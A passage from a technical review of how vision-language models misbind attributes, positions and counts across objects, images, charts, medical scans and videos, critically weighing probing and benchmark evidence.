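Another possibility is that a model represents the objects separately but fails to count them, or counts them correctly but gives the wrong number. The mechanistic studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly support some version of this explanation.

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count black stones on a Go board. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training boards had at most 49 stones. On boards with 50 or more, its accuracy was zero. Many of its answers were 49, the highest count in its training images, or small numbers such as 5 and 6. Yet a probe applied to each visual token detected the stones perfectly. When the model had to judge whether a board with 50 to 99 stones matched the number of characters in a list, it was right more than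 70% of the time (guessing gives 50%). The researchers then tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a large open model, on smaller boards. Its accuracy fell sharply beyond five stones and approached zero by 15, while the count recovered from the probe was off by less than 0.1 on average.

Pang and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the quantity but fail to map it to a number word. The probe results don't quite establish this, because the probe detects stones one token at a time and the researchers then add up the detections themselves. The results show that the model represents individual stones, but not that it counts them. The researchers also made each stone exactly the size of one visual token, so the image was already divided into objects. A model might handle such a board well and still merge objects that span several tokens. The comparison task is better evidence, at least for the small model,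 that the model has some information about the total.

El-Shangiti and colleagues trained probes on the last text position instead, where the model has already gathered the information it uses to answer. Most types of probe recovered the correct count well, even in models that usually answered wrongly. The researchers then changed the internal state of InternVL2-1B by adding a vector that pointed from the number it had given towards the correct one. Accuracy on scenes of entirely different objects rose from about 27% to 46%, while random vectors didn't help. This shows that the direction influences the model's answer, but the researchers used the correct count to choose the vector. Showing that the model had the right count and failed to use it would require an intervention that doesn't supply the answer.

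Che and colleagues raise a more general worry about such probes, because a probe can count simple artificial objects with over 99% accuracy before the language model has processed the image. They used activation patching instead, with 100 pairs of images that differed only in the number of black dots. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the vectors of all the image tokens at layers up to about 15 changed the answer. After that, the influence moved to the last position of the prompt, where it peaked at layer 23. The correct number became the most probable word only in the last two layers.

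This shows where the count passes through the model, but not where it goes wrong. When Che and colleagues plotted the model's internal states, images with one to four dots formed separate clusters, while those with more dots increasingly overlapped. That suggests the total itself, and not just the choice of number word, becomes imprecise as it grows. Such plots can distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

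Counting events in a video is a useful comparison because the events happen one after another and don't compete for attention in a single image. *RepProbe* (2026) found that probes recovered the number of repeated actions from the final layer far more accurately than the models reported it. Qwen3-VL's answers clustered on "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2's on "eighteen". Evidently, models can go wrong when stating a total even if there aren't many similar objects to tell apart.

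If a model miscounts because it merges objects, probes should fail to find separate signals for those objects, and errors should depend on how similar and how close together the objects are. If the model instead fails when naming the number, the separate signals should remain intact, and its answers should drift towards the same few numbers however the objects are arranged. Published results show both patterns. Spacing strongly affects answers about overlapping circles, while models mostly repeat the same few numbers for large Go boards and videos. Miscounting may have more than one cause, and a wrong total alone is poor evidence of a binding error.

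Newer models can also handle harder images. In Wick's counting task, which shows one to four Ts among Ls, with up to 32 letters in all, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the exact number 97% of the time and GPT-5.5 99% of the time. GPT-5.5 used more than a thousand reasoning tokens on the most crowded images. However, the 2024 models could already count four objects when nothing else was in the picture, so this task tests finding the targets more than keeping a large total.

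### From drawn scenes to ordinary pictures

Artificial scenes let researchers change one thing at a time. They can move the same circles apart, or swap yellow circles for blue squares, and attribute any difference in errors to that change. Photographs rarely allow this, because objects that share a colour tend to differ in size, lighting and how often they appear in training data.

The error rates don't carry over to ordinary use. They depend on choices such as whether a scene holds 8 objects or 256, and artificial pictures can be harder or easier than realistic ones. Qwen3-VL-8B counted 89% of Che and colleagues' photorealistic images correctly, compared with 73% of the images of black dots. The altered animals in Vo and colleagues' benchmark also look realistic, but models got almost all of them wrong. To estimate how often users encounter misbinding, researchers need ordinary photographs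 and a way to trace each wrong answer to the object it came from.

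## Tests on photographs that trace a wrong answer to another object

Ordinary accuracy can't show which object a wrong answer came from, because it counts a colour copied from the next car the same as a colour found nowhere in the picture. Object-presence tests such as POPE don't detect misbinding either. The AMBER benchmark also covers attributes and relations, according to a comparison in *KnowHal* (2026), but it scores a wrong attribute the same whether or not another object in view has it.

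Finer error categories don't necessarily show whether a wrong answer came from another object. *HalluScope* (2026) sorts errors into twelve types, but one type, the wrong colour for a correctly identified object, includes both a misread colour and the colour of a neighbouring object. Chodavarapu came closer to separating the two by offering two wrong options with each colour question, one the colour of another labelled object and the other an unrelated colour. But a model that guesses between the two wrong options will pick the other object's colour half the time.

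### The InstaBind-Lite test

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, built a test that can trace a wrong answer to its source. They collected 524 photographs, more than half of them from the web, with 529 groups of three to six objects of the same class, such as cars, cups or people. For each of the 1,773 objects they recorded the colour (for people, the colour of their upper clothing), the place in the left-to-right order and a bounding box. They removed photographs with tiny objects, heavy overlap or uncertain colours. They then generated 9,580 questions at four levels:

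| Level | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Position to colour | "What color is the leftmost car?" | 1,773 |
| 2. Colour to position | "Where is the red car?" | 1,773 |
| 3. Neighbour to colour | "What color is the car to the right of the red car?" | 2,488 |
| 4. Yes or no | "Is the middle car red?" | 3,546 |

A wrong answer counts as a misbinding if it matches the colour or position of another object in the group. Let Q be the number of questions, W the number of wrong answers, M the number of misbindings, and A the number of misbindings whose source stands directly next to the target in the left-to-right order. The three main measures are

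misbinding rate = M / Q, share of errors = M / W, adjacent share = A / M.

Xu and colleagues tested five open models and two commercial ones, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus:

| Model | Accuracy | Misbinding rate | Share of errors | Answers outside the group | Adjacent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.37% | 34.01% | 74.54% | 7.89% | 78.70% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.18% | 18.96% | 65.77% | 7.13% | 80.51% |
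| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.30% | 18.58% | 67.07% | 6.88% | 76.97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.89% | 13.65% | 56.62% | 7.07% | 82.65% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.69% | 14.01% | 60.10% | 7.36% | 84.65% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.13% | 5.79% | 29.15% | 9.66% | 78.38% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.52% | 9.31% | 50.40% | 7.53% | 84.64% |

The misbinding rate averages 19.84% for the open models and 7.55% for the commercial ones. Answers that match no object in the group are about equally common in all seven models, so most of the difference in accuracy between the weakest model and the strongest comes from misbinding. The two commercial models have nearly the same accuracy, but Gemini's misbinding rate is more than a third lower than the other's. Gemini is also the only model that misbinds less often than it gives an answer matching no object in the group.

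Xu and colleagues call the answers from outside the group hallucinations, but these include both misread colours and colours taken from objects of another class, such as a green van behind the cars. Giving a car the van's colour is also a misbinding, but the test doesn't count it as one.

The automatic sorting seems reliable, since people who checked 200 answers from the open models agreed with its category every time. But the rates don't apply to everyday use, because every photograph in the set contains at least two distractor objects, each with a different colour.

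### What happens when the rivals are cropped out

Some of the recorded misbindings may be recognition failures, such as a grey car misread as white when a white car happens to be in the same row. Removing the other cars from the photograph and asking the model again is one way to estimate how many.

For the 4,261 questions at levels 1 and 3, Xu and colleagues cropped each photograph to the target's bounding box plus a margin of 15% of its width and height, and asked for the colour of the object shown. The last column below gives the share of wrong answers that named the colour of another object in the original group, which is the misbinding rate divided by the error rate.

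| Model | Accuracy, full → cropped | Misbinding rate, full → cropped | Share of errors, full → cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48% → 68% | 34.3% → 15.2% | 66% → 48% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 62% → 71% | 21.8% → 11.2% | 58% → 39% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64% → 70% | 20.6% → 15.6% | 57% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70% → 69% | 14.6% → 12.7% | 48% → 42% |
| InternVL3-8B | 70% → 67% | 13.6% → 13.4% | 45% → 40% |
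| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 71% → 72% | 7.2% → 9.0% | 25% → 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74% → 72% | 8.9% → 10.0% | 34% → 36% |

The three weakest models improved a lot. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose by 20 points and its misbinding rate fell by 19, which is good evidence that it often took colours from the other objects. The fall in misbinding rate for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 was small enough to be due to chance. The two commercial models misbound slightly more often on the crops, although the increase for Qwen3-VL-Plus was within the margin of error.

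Xu and colleagues conclude that cropping is not a universal remedy. The results also give little sign that neighbouring objects cause the strong models' errors on these questions. Gemini and Qwen3-VL-Plus make about as many "misbindings" on the crops as on the full photographs. Most of those on the crops must be misread colours that happen to match another object's, since a model can hardly copy a colour from a car that is no longer in the picture.

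The accuracies support the same conclusion. All seven models score between 67% and 72% on the crops, where they only have to name the colour of one object. Something other than binding must cause the remaining errors, perhaps small crops or disagreements over colour names. The commercial models score 71% and 74% on the full photographs, so they seem to lose very little accuracy when they also have to find the right object.

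This argument has two weaknesses. A 15% margin can include part of an overlapping neighbour, so some misbindings on the crops may be real. Cropping can also create new errors by removing information the model needs. Qwen2.5-VL scored 73% with a wider margin of 50%, better than on either the full photograph or the tight crop. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in radiology images. Cropping each image to the correct organ lowered accuracy on yes-or-no and one-word questions for all four models, by between 0.9 and 18 points. If cropping harms colour naming in a similar way, it could hide a real benefit from removing rival objects.

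The other two levels of question are harder to interpret. When a model has to say where the red car is in a row of three, any wrong position belongs to another car, so even a wrong blind guess counts as misbinding. A wrong "yes" to a yes-or-no question can point to another object only if the question was written to include that object's colour. The published totals imply that misbinding makes up about 76% of Qwen3-VL-Plus's errors at levels 2 and 4, compared with 34% at levels 1 and 3. Its overall figure of 50% therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions.

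### Listing the objects first

Xu and colleagues also told the open models to list the objects from left to right with their colours before answering. The models still received the whole photograph, but they had to write down which colour went with which object.

InternVL3's misbinding rate fell from 14.0% to 9.7%, and MiniCPM-V's from 19.0% to 15.5%. Their accuracy rose by only about two points, so other kinds of error replaced some of the misbindings. Qwen2.5-VL made slightly fewer misbindings but lost almost three points of accuracy, and LLaVA-OneVision got slightly worse on both measures. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 54% to 32%, while its misbinding rate stayed almost the same. It probably couldn't follow the longer instruction, since most of its new errors didn't involve other objects in the group.

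InternVL3's result is the most interesting because cropping had hardly helped it. One possible reason is that listing also helps with questions about positions, which the crop test left out. The list may also have helped the model keep count of places in the row. Results for each level would help distinguish these explanations.

### Do the wrong answers come from neighbours?

In about 81% of the misbindings, the wrong answer came from an object directly next to the target, in both the open and the commercial models. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects of the same class compete inside the model. But most objects in a short row are neighbours anyway, so the figure means little without the rate expected by chance.

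Suppose a model picks one of the other objects at random. A row of n objects has n − 1 neighbouring pairs out of n(n − 1)/2 pairs in total, so the chance of picking a neighbour is

(n − 1) / (n(n − 1)/2) = 2/n.

The chance level is two thirds for a group of three objects, one half for four, two fifths for five and one third for six. The set has 391 groups of three, 98 of four, 32 of five and 8 of six. If each object is the target equally often, the overall chance level is 2 × 529 / 1,773, or about 60%.

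The observed 81% is about 21 points above this, and the lowest confidence limit for any of the seven models is 74%. But a 21-point excess would arise if only about half of misbindings were certain to come from a neighbour and the rest came from a random object in the group.

The design of the questions could account for part of the excess. At level 3, the question mentions a neighbour of the target. A model asked for the colour of the car to the right of the red car may answer "red" just by repeating a word from the prompt, and the test will count this as an adjacent misbinding. These questions are also more often about middle objects than end objects, because middle objects have two neighbours. This raises their chance level to about 66% even without repetition.

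Repetition alone probably can't explain the whole excess, because it would have to account for about half of all misbindings, and level 3 makes up only about a quarter of the questions. Middle objects may matter more. In a group of three, both of the other objects are neighbours of the middle one, so every misbinding about it counts as adjacent. If the source is random, only half of the misbindings about an end object do. A model with no preference for neighbours would therefore still reach an adjacent share of 81% if 62% of the misbindings in such groups concerned the middle object. That is plausible, because "leftmost" and "rightmost" may well be easier to find than "middle". The adjacent share for level 1 alone, with end and middle objects counted separately, would be a much better test.

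Even a clear preference for neighbours would not show what kind of closeness matters, because Xu and colleagues measured closeness by the objects' left-to-right order. They acknowledge that two neighbours in this order can be far apart in the picture.

### Pairing or selection

InstaBind-Lite also can't distinguish pairing errors from selection errors, because each answer contains only one feature. Cropping doesn't help, since it removes both the rival's colour and the need to find the target.

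For a row of people, researchers could instead ask what colour shirt the leftmost person is wearing and what that person is holding. It would be a selection error if both parts of the answer described the next person, and a pairing error if one part described each person. Most of the photographs would need new labels, and neighbours would have to differ in both shirt colour and what they are holding.

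### What share of false statements is misbinding?

In InstaBind-Lite, between 29% and 75% of wrong answers count as misbindings, depending on the model. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which wasn't built around rival objects, gives very different results. It has about 50,000 questions on 4,678 images, covering four tasks: noticing that an editor had removed an object, reporting an attribute that contradicts common knowledge (such as a squirrel with spiky quills), finding the change between two versions of a picture, and counting objects in crowded scenes. It tested thirteen open models. When a model reasoned in writing and still answered wrongly, a language model read the reasoning and assigned a cause.

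Only the task with two versions of a picture has a category for misbinding, where the model detects a change but assigns it to the wrong object, place or type of edit. Misbinding accounts for 9.6% of the errors in that task. In 48% of the errors the model treated the two pictures as identical, and in 42% it missed a small detail. For the altered attributes, most errors came from the model stating what is usually true.

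The 9.6% figure is not a good estimate of misbinding in general. It includes cases where the model named the right object but the wrong type of edit, such as "moved" for "removed". In the other three tasks, a misbinding would have to be counted under another category. The labels also depend on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached the answer.

Each test finds the kind of error that its pictures are likely to cause. Every InstaBind-Lite question involves competing objects with different colours, while two of the ReactBench tasks use pictures that conflict with the model's expectations. Neither test measures what share of the false statements users encounter is due to misbinding.

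### Left and right in medical images

Misbinding in medical images could cause harm, because a report that describes a real lesion on the wrong side could lead to treatment of the wrong side. In *Limitations in Chest X-Ray Interpretation by Vision-Capable Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two lung specialists graded descriptions of 247 chest X-rays by four models from 2024. They counted wrong sides separately from missed lesions and wrong diagnoses. Gemini 1.5 Pro detected the abnormality but gave the wrong side in 30 cases, Gemini 1.0 in 27, GPT-4o in 21 and GPT-4 Turbo in 4, partly because GPT-4 Turbo rarely detected anything.

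These models had detected something and given it the wrong position. But a chest X-ray normally shows the patient's right side on the left of the image. A model that doesn't apply this convention will swap the sides even if it has located the lesion correctly in the image.

A test by Chen, Shi and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. They asked models to draw a box around an organ on a named side, such as the left kidney, and checked whether the centre of the box fell in the correct half of the image. Each model produced 56 usable boxes. GPT-5.5 never chose the wrong half, Gemini-2.5-Pro did so 5% of the time, Gemini-3-Flash 32% and GPT-5.1 75%. A model that couldn't tell the sides apart would be wrong about half the time, so GPT-5.1 apparently distinguished them and then reversed them. The outcome is a selection error, but a wrong rule about left and right seems a better explanation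 than interference between the two kidneys.

A model can also get a position wrong by answering from memory instead of from the picture. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) randomly rotated and flipped CT slices of the abdomen and asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Pixtral and Janus Pro all scored about 50%, the same as guessing. On the left-right questions, GPT-4o's answers agreed with the picture 51% of the time and with normal anatomy 76% of the time.

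They then placed letters, numbers or coloured dots on the two organs. With letters, GPT-4o scored 60% when the question also named the organs and more than 85% when it mentioned only the letters. The marked pictures were the same in both conditions, so the model could read the positions but tended to give the textbook answer when the question included the names. Pixtral showed a similar pattern. Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro did not, and Llama 3.2 had trouble even with two marks on a white background.

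A false "left" in a medical report has at least three possible sources besides misbinding: a misread image, the mirror convention and the model's memory of normal anatomy. Wolf and colleagues' design separates memory from the other sources well. None of these studies shows that a model assigned one lesion's position to another. Showing that would require images with a different lesion on each side.

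### Labels and values in charts and tables

Reading a chart with a legend requires binding. The legend may show that the blue line is sales in France, and the reader has to match this label to the right line. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the steps separately. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model, read the legend correctly 91% of the time, matched labels to marks 84% of the time and read off values 78% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B scored 86% for reading the legend but 69% for matching.

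The drop shows that models can read a legend and still fail to use it. But a failed match can also come from a thin line or a pattern that is hard to see, so it doesn't prove that the model attached the label to the wrong mark. Pattern had a large effect. When filled areas differed only in texture, Qwen3.5-27B read the legend correctly 83% of the time but matched it to the chart only 50% of the time.

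Another of their experiments does trace wrong answers to a source, the label's place in the legend. They asked Qwen3.5-27B for the rank of a series in the chart, such as its place from the top, and rotated the order of the legend entries while the chart stayed the same. The model was right 58% of the time when the label's place in the legend matched the correct rank. When the two differed, it was right 30% of the time and gave the label's place in the legend 36% of the time.

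That number alone is weak evidence, because with three series a random wrong answer would match the legend half the time. The repeated rotations give better evidence. For 16% of the series, the model's answer followed the legend in every rotation. With three series, a model that guessed each time would do this only about 4% of the time, and less often with more series. In these cases the model seems to have reported a position from one region of the image as a position in another, which fits the definition of misbinding. It could also have learned that legends usually follow the order of the lines, and used this as a shortcut without looking for the right line.

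Tables allow a similar check, since a wrong value may sit in a neighbouring row or column. For *MERIT* (2026), a language model compared the wrong answers of Qwen3-VL-8B with the correct tables. Of 405 errors, 57 came from misread or missed cells and 27 (about 7%) from values placed in the wrong row or column or under the wrong header. Faulty reasoning explained about half. *TableVista* (2026) reports the opposite balance between misreading and misplacement for 100 errors by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, with 32% due to spatial alignment and only 4% to text recognition alone. The two papers use different tables and error categories, so their results don't really conflict, but they don't give a stable estimate of how often misplacement causes errors.

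A value from the wrong row isn't enough to diagnose misbinding, as one case from *TableVista* shows. The model had to compare several rows and report a value from the one that met a condition. It kept the rows aligned but misread a digit, which made the comparison wrong, so it returned a real value from the wrong row. Someone who saw only the answer would think it had confused two rows.

*ExBind* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, 120 tables as text and asked for the identifier of one cell in each. The model chose the wrong cell 57 times, always in the right row but the wrong column. When asked for the status of the project owned by Team B, for example, it returned the cell with the owner. That cell matches words in the request, much as the answer "red" matches a word in a question about the car next to the red one. The model had no image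 to misread, so at least some errors of this kind can arise in the language backbone alone.

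## Confusing the contents of several images

Cross-image leakage occurs when a user gives a model several images and content from one appears in the model's answer about another. The boundaries between images only partly prevent this, although splitting a crowded picture into separate images reduced errors in some earlier tests, such as GPT-4V's visual analogies and the reported Raven-matrix case.

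### One sequence for all the images

The vision encoder usually processes each image separately, so their contents can't mix at that stage. The software then puts the visual tokens from all the images into one sequence with the text. Special tokens called delimiters mark where each image starts and ends, although some models use only a line break.

Most language backbones use causal attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The second image's tokens can therefore take in content from the first image, but not the reverse. The question and answer come after both images, so their tokens can take in content from either. The contents of the two images can mix in the second image's tokens or in the text tokens.

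*Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines what the delimiters do. Removing them lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on Mantis-Eval, a set of questions about several images, from 59.9% to 53.5%. Replacing them with other special tokens hardly helped. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the input no longer looked like the training data, but the attention patterns suggest that the delimiters have a more specific role. Each image's tokens attend strongly to their own delimiter, so the attention heads add nearly the same vector to all of that image's tokens, and this vector works like the object tags described earlier. In one example, the third image's tokens received about 15 times as much from their own delimiter as from the second image's.

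Some attention still crosses the boundaries between images. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the delimiters' vectors by a constant greater than one, attention from the third image to the first two fell by about half and accuracy rose to 63.1%, though most other models gained less.

### Merged captions

In *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how a second image affects answers about a target image. For each of 500 image pairs from VisMin, a benchmark of images with minimal differences, they offered the model three captions: one for the target, one for the other image, and one that merged the two. If the target shows yellow tulips and the other image shows red roses, the merged caption is "yellow tulips and red roses".

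When shown only the target image, Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured the correct caption. When shown both images, the typical probability of each caption moved close to one third, and the three distributions became almost indistinguishable. Park and colleagues interpret this as leakage, but a model that had become unable to judge the captions would also give each about a third. Probabilities this even are also not a sign of confidence.

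They also illustrated the effect by changing the second image. With blue irises next to the tulips, the model chose "yellow tulips and blue irises", and with sunflowers it chose "yellow tulips and sunflowers". The false detail changed with the second image, as expected from leakage. However, the merged option presumably changed too, so the model could not choose a flower that was in neither picture. A fourth option with such a flower would make this a much better test.

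Shown a picture of bananas followed by one of oranges, a model mentioned both fruits in its free description of either image. With causal attention, the first image's tokens can't contain information from the second, so information about the oranges must have entered the first image's description at the text positions.

Park and colleagues also compared the average final vectors of different images. Processing the images together made these vectors more similar in Qwen3-VL-8B (from 0.340 to 0.366), but not in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.336 and 0.335). Yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose merged captions more often when it had two images, which again suggests that some of the mixing happens outside the image tokens, though an average over a whole image is a coarse measure.

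### Mixing contents or picking the wrong image

Suppose the first image shows yellow tulips in a vase and the second shows red roses in a basket. If a model describes the first image as "yellow tulips in a basket", it has combined the contents of both, which is a pairing error. If it answers "red roses in a basket", it has described the wrong image, which is a selection error. "Yellow tulips and red roses" is harder to classify because it correctly describes the two images together. A model that overlooked the words "the first image" could give this answer without confusing the images' contents.

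Qwen3-VL-8B seems to have made selection errors. Its accuracy fell from 85% with one image to 77% with two, even though it chose the merged caption less often. The only other wrong option was the other image's caption, so the model must have chosen that caption more often, by over eight percentage points. Park and colleagues also count this as leakage, but the model may have kept the contents of the two images separate.

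Lee and colleagues show a similar case. The correct answer to one question was "polar bears and camels", in the order of the images, but Qwen2.5-VL answered "camels and polar bears". It had recognised both animals but assigned each to the wrong image.

*Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks* (Li, 2026) describes how a model might confuse the contents of several images. In one example, InternVL3.5-8B wrote about the second image while attending mostly to the first, and wrongly concluded that the second showed the building it was looking for. This is a single case from unfinished work, and attention weights alone don't show what caused the answer.

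Benchmarks give broader but less specific evidence. The earlier *MIHBench* (2025) mainly tests whether models can tell if objects are present. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also tests attributes, counts and positions, and covers 29 models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored 64% and 63% overall. The models averaged only 27% on questions about which image contained an object with a given attribute, such as a red car. Min and colleagues conclude that models often detect that such an object is present but can't locate it. Guessing may explain part of the gap between the presence and location scores, since many of the presence questions need only a yes or no.

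The study also found that asking about each image separately and then combining the answers worked better than asking whether an object was in any of the images. Leakage can't easily explain this result. If a zebra from the third image leaks into the model's account of the first, "yes" is still the right answer to whether any image contains a zebra.

Swapping the images tests more directly whether a model keeps track of their order. *Lost in Space?* (2026) swapped pairs of views in questions about how the camera had moved between them, which reverses the correct answer. GPT-5 reversed its answer only 59.7% of the time. But a model that guessed because it couldn't judge camera movement would do so half the time, even if it kept track of the order.

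### Hiding all images but one

Park and colleagues' remedy, FOCUS, requires no training. For a question about N images, it works as follows:

1. The software makes N copies of the input. Copy i leaves image i clean and blends random noise into the others, which keep their places in the sequence.
2. It makes one more copy with noise in every image.
3. The model processes all N + 1 copies. Each run produces a list of logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into word probabilities.
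4. The software subtracts a fraction α of the noise-only logits from those of each other run, adds up the results and chooses the next word from the total:

ℓ_final = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − α ℓ_noise).

The table shows results on Winoground and VisMin, two tests where the model matches images to captions. Each Winoground item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A model earns a point on the image score only if it picks the right image for both captions. The easier part of VisMin covers objects and attributes, and the harder part covers relations and counts.

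| Model | Test | Image score without FOCUS | With FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | Winoground | 6.25 | 27.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Winoground | 39.75 | 58.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Winoground | 54.75 | 70.50 |
| InternVL3-2B | VisMin, easier | 29.96 | 74.33 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VisMin, easier | 93.24 | 93.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VisMin, harder | 56.65 | 59.13 |

Some of these gains may have little to do with leakage. Random guessing scores 25, while always choosing the first image scores 0. InternVL3-2B's score of 6.25 on Winoground therefore suggests a strong preference for one position, and FOCUS raised that score only to about the level of random guessing.

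The same could be true of part of the gain in better models. Suppose a model knows the answer for a share k of the items and always picks the same position for the rest. If it guessed at random on those instead, its score would rise from k to k + (1 − k)/4. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would rise from 39.75 to about 55, most of the way to 58.50. InternVL3-2B would rise only to 47 on the easier VisMin items, far below the 74 it reached, so losing a fixed preference can't be the whole explanation.

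Qwen3-VL-8B had almost no room to improve on the easier items, but it gained only 2.5 points on the harder ones. On Mantis-Eval, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 70.05% with or without FOCUS. FOCUS also becomes slow with many images. In a timing test with 16 images, each answer took 14.3 seconds instead of 2.5.

### What the ablation shows about the cause

Park and colleagues tested FOCUS with parts of it removed. On validation questions from Mantis-Eval, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 76.19% with the full method, 71.43% without the masking and 61.90% without the noise subtraction. If leakage between images were the main problem, one would expect the score to fall most without the masking, which hides the other images. The noise subtraction instead removes the model's bias towards certain answers whatever the images show, which could include a preference for one option or position.

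Park and colleagues instead propose that the noise creates false signals of its own, which the subtraction cancels. If so, the large drop shows only that masking has a harmful side effect.

The experiment is too small to decide between these explanations. The three percentages correspond to 16, 15 and 13 correct answers out of 21, so the highest score is one question above the second and three above the third. On the much larger test set, leaving out the subtraction lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, from 70.05% to 69.12%.

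A comparison on MIRB, another multi-image benchmark, gives the leakage explanation more support. Subtracting a noise-only run from an ordinary run with all the images visible lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy from 48.0% to 44.8%, while FOCUS raised it to 48.9%. Subtraction alone evidently doesn't produce the gain, but the gain is small, and the setting chosen for this model blended only 10% noise into the "hidden" images, leaving them mostly visible.

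Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, attribute poor results with several images to position bias. They shuffled images in questions where the order didn't matter. GPT-4o and most of the open models tested gave conflicting answers to roughly 25–30% of the questions between the best and worst orders. Blocking all attention between images made accuracy more even across positions but lowered it overall. Letting earlier images attend partly to later ones raised accuracy by two to three points on average, so attention between images isn't harmful in itself.

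Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026), in *More Images, More Problems?*, attribute the problem to the length of the sequence. When they averaged neighbouring visual tokens, cutting the number to between a quarter and an eighth of the original, three older open models became better at counting objects across ten images. Removing detail from the images without shortening the sequence didn't have this effect. Fine-tuning with a mask on attention between images also improved results, so the loss Tian and colleagues saw when they blocked this attention may have arisen because the models had never trained without it.

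### Events credited to the wrong part of a video

A video model receives a series of frames, sometimes with no delimiters between them. The survey *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "referential inconsistency" for answers that conflate people or scenes from different times.

Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues (2026), in *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models*, tested for this by inserting adverts into longer videos. For example, when a McDonald's advert interrupts a documentary about the astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson, they ask the model whether Tyson is having McDonald's. One control question is about ramen, which appears nowhere, to measure how often the model says "yes" regardless. Another is about something Tyson really does in the video.

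| Model | Wrong "yes", advert content | Wrong "yes", absent content | Wrong "no", true event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-Multimodal | 63% | 41% | 3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 40% | 11% | 3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 15% | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| Gemma4-31B | 4% | 2% | 10% |
| Mean of 11 models | 26% | 12% | 7% |

The advert's content raised the rate of false "yes" answers by an average of 14 percentage points. In real YouTube videos with sponsored segments, the difference was 18 points. This is good evidence that content elsewhere in the video causes many of these errors. It doesn't quite show that the models attributed the eating to Tyson, since a model might answer "yes" merely because Tyson and McDonald's both appear. Asking the models to describe what Tyson does would distinguish between these explanations.

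Qwen3-VL-8B's low rate is less impressive because the model also denied a fifth of the true events. Gemma4-31B denied true events half as often and was misled by the adverts just as rarely.

Showing Qwen3.5-9B more frames didn't reduce these errors. In videos made of five joined clips, the models confused events more often when the relevant clips were closer together, while errors on the control questions depended less on distance. This fits interference between nearby content better than a general inability to follow long videos.

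Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ELV-Halluc*, studied videos whose events are related, where confusion might be easier. Their measure compares accuracy on questions whose false details come from elsewhere in the video (InAcc) with accuracy on questions whose false details come from outside it (OutAcc):

ratio = (OutAcc − InAcc) / (1 − InAcc).

This is the share of errors on the first kind of question that would disappear if the model did as well on it as on the second. *EVA* (2026), which presents a video agent, reports 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5% for the agent. The same formula applied to the average results with inserted adverts gives 54%. The two tests use different models and questions, so the size of the problem depends on how researchers measure it.

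Models also often fail to detect when events are out of order. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 91.3% accuracy on spatial anomalies, such as an inserted object, but only 30.6% on temporal ones. Models routinely described shuffled frames as a coherent sequence. They may have lost the order of the frames, or they may have encoded it but described what normally happens instead.

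## Probing what the model has encoded

When a model wrongly answers that the left car is blue, we can't tell from the answer whether it encoded the correct colour somewhere. Researchers have used probes to look for such information, first in vision encoders and later in language backbones. Much of this work concerns CLIP, which matches images with captions, because LLaVA and several other vision-language models use its vision encoder.

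### Why CLIP looked like a bag of words

CLIP got its poor reputation from caption-matching tests. One is Winoground (Thrush and colleagues, 2022), the reordered-caption test described earlier. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that CLIP often behaves as if an image or caption were a "bag of words", an unordered collection of concepts. SugarCrepe (Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) uses wrong captions that are fluent and sensible, so a model can't reject them just because they read oddly.

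Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, reproduced the binding failure with computer-generated scenes of two objects. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "blue cube and red sphere" for a red cube and a blue sphere. It was right 56% of the time on coloured shapes and 50–51% on two sets of animal scenes, compared with 50% for random guessing.

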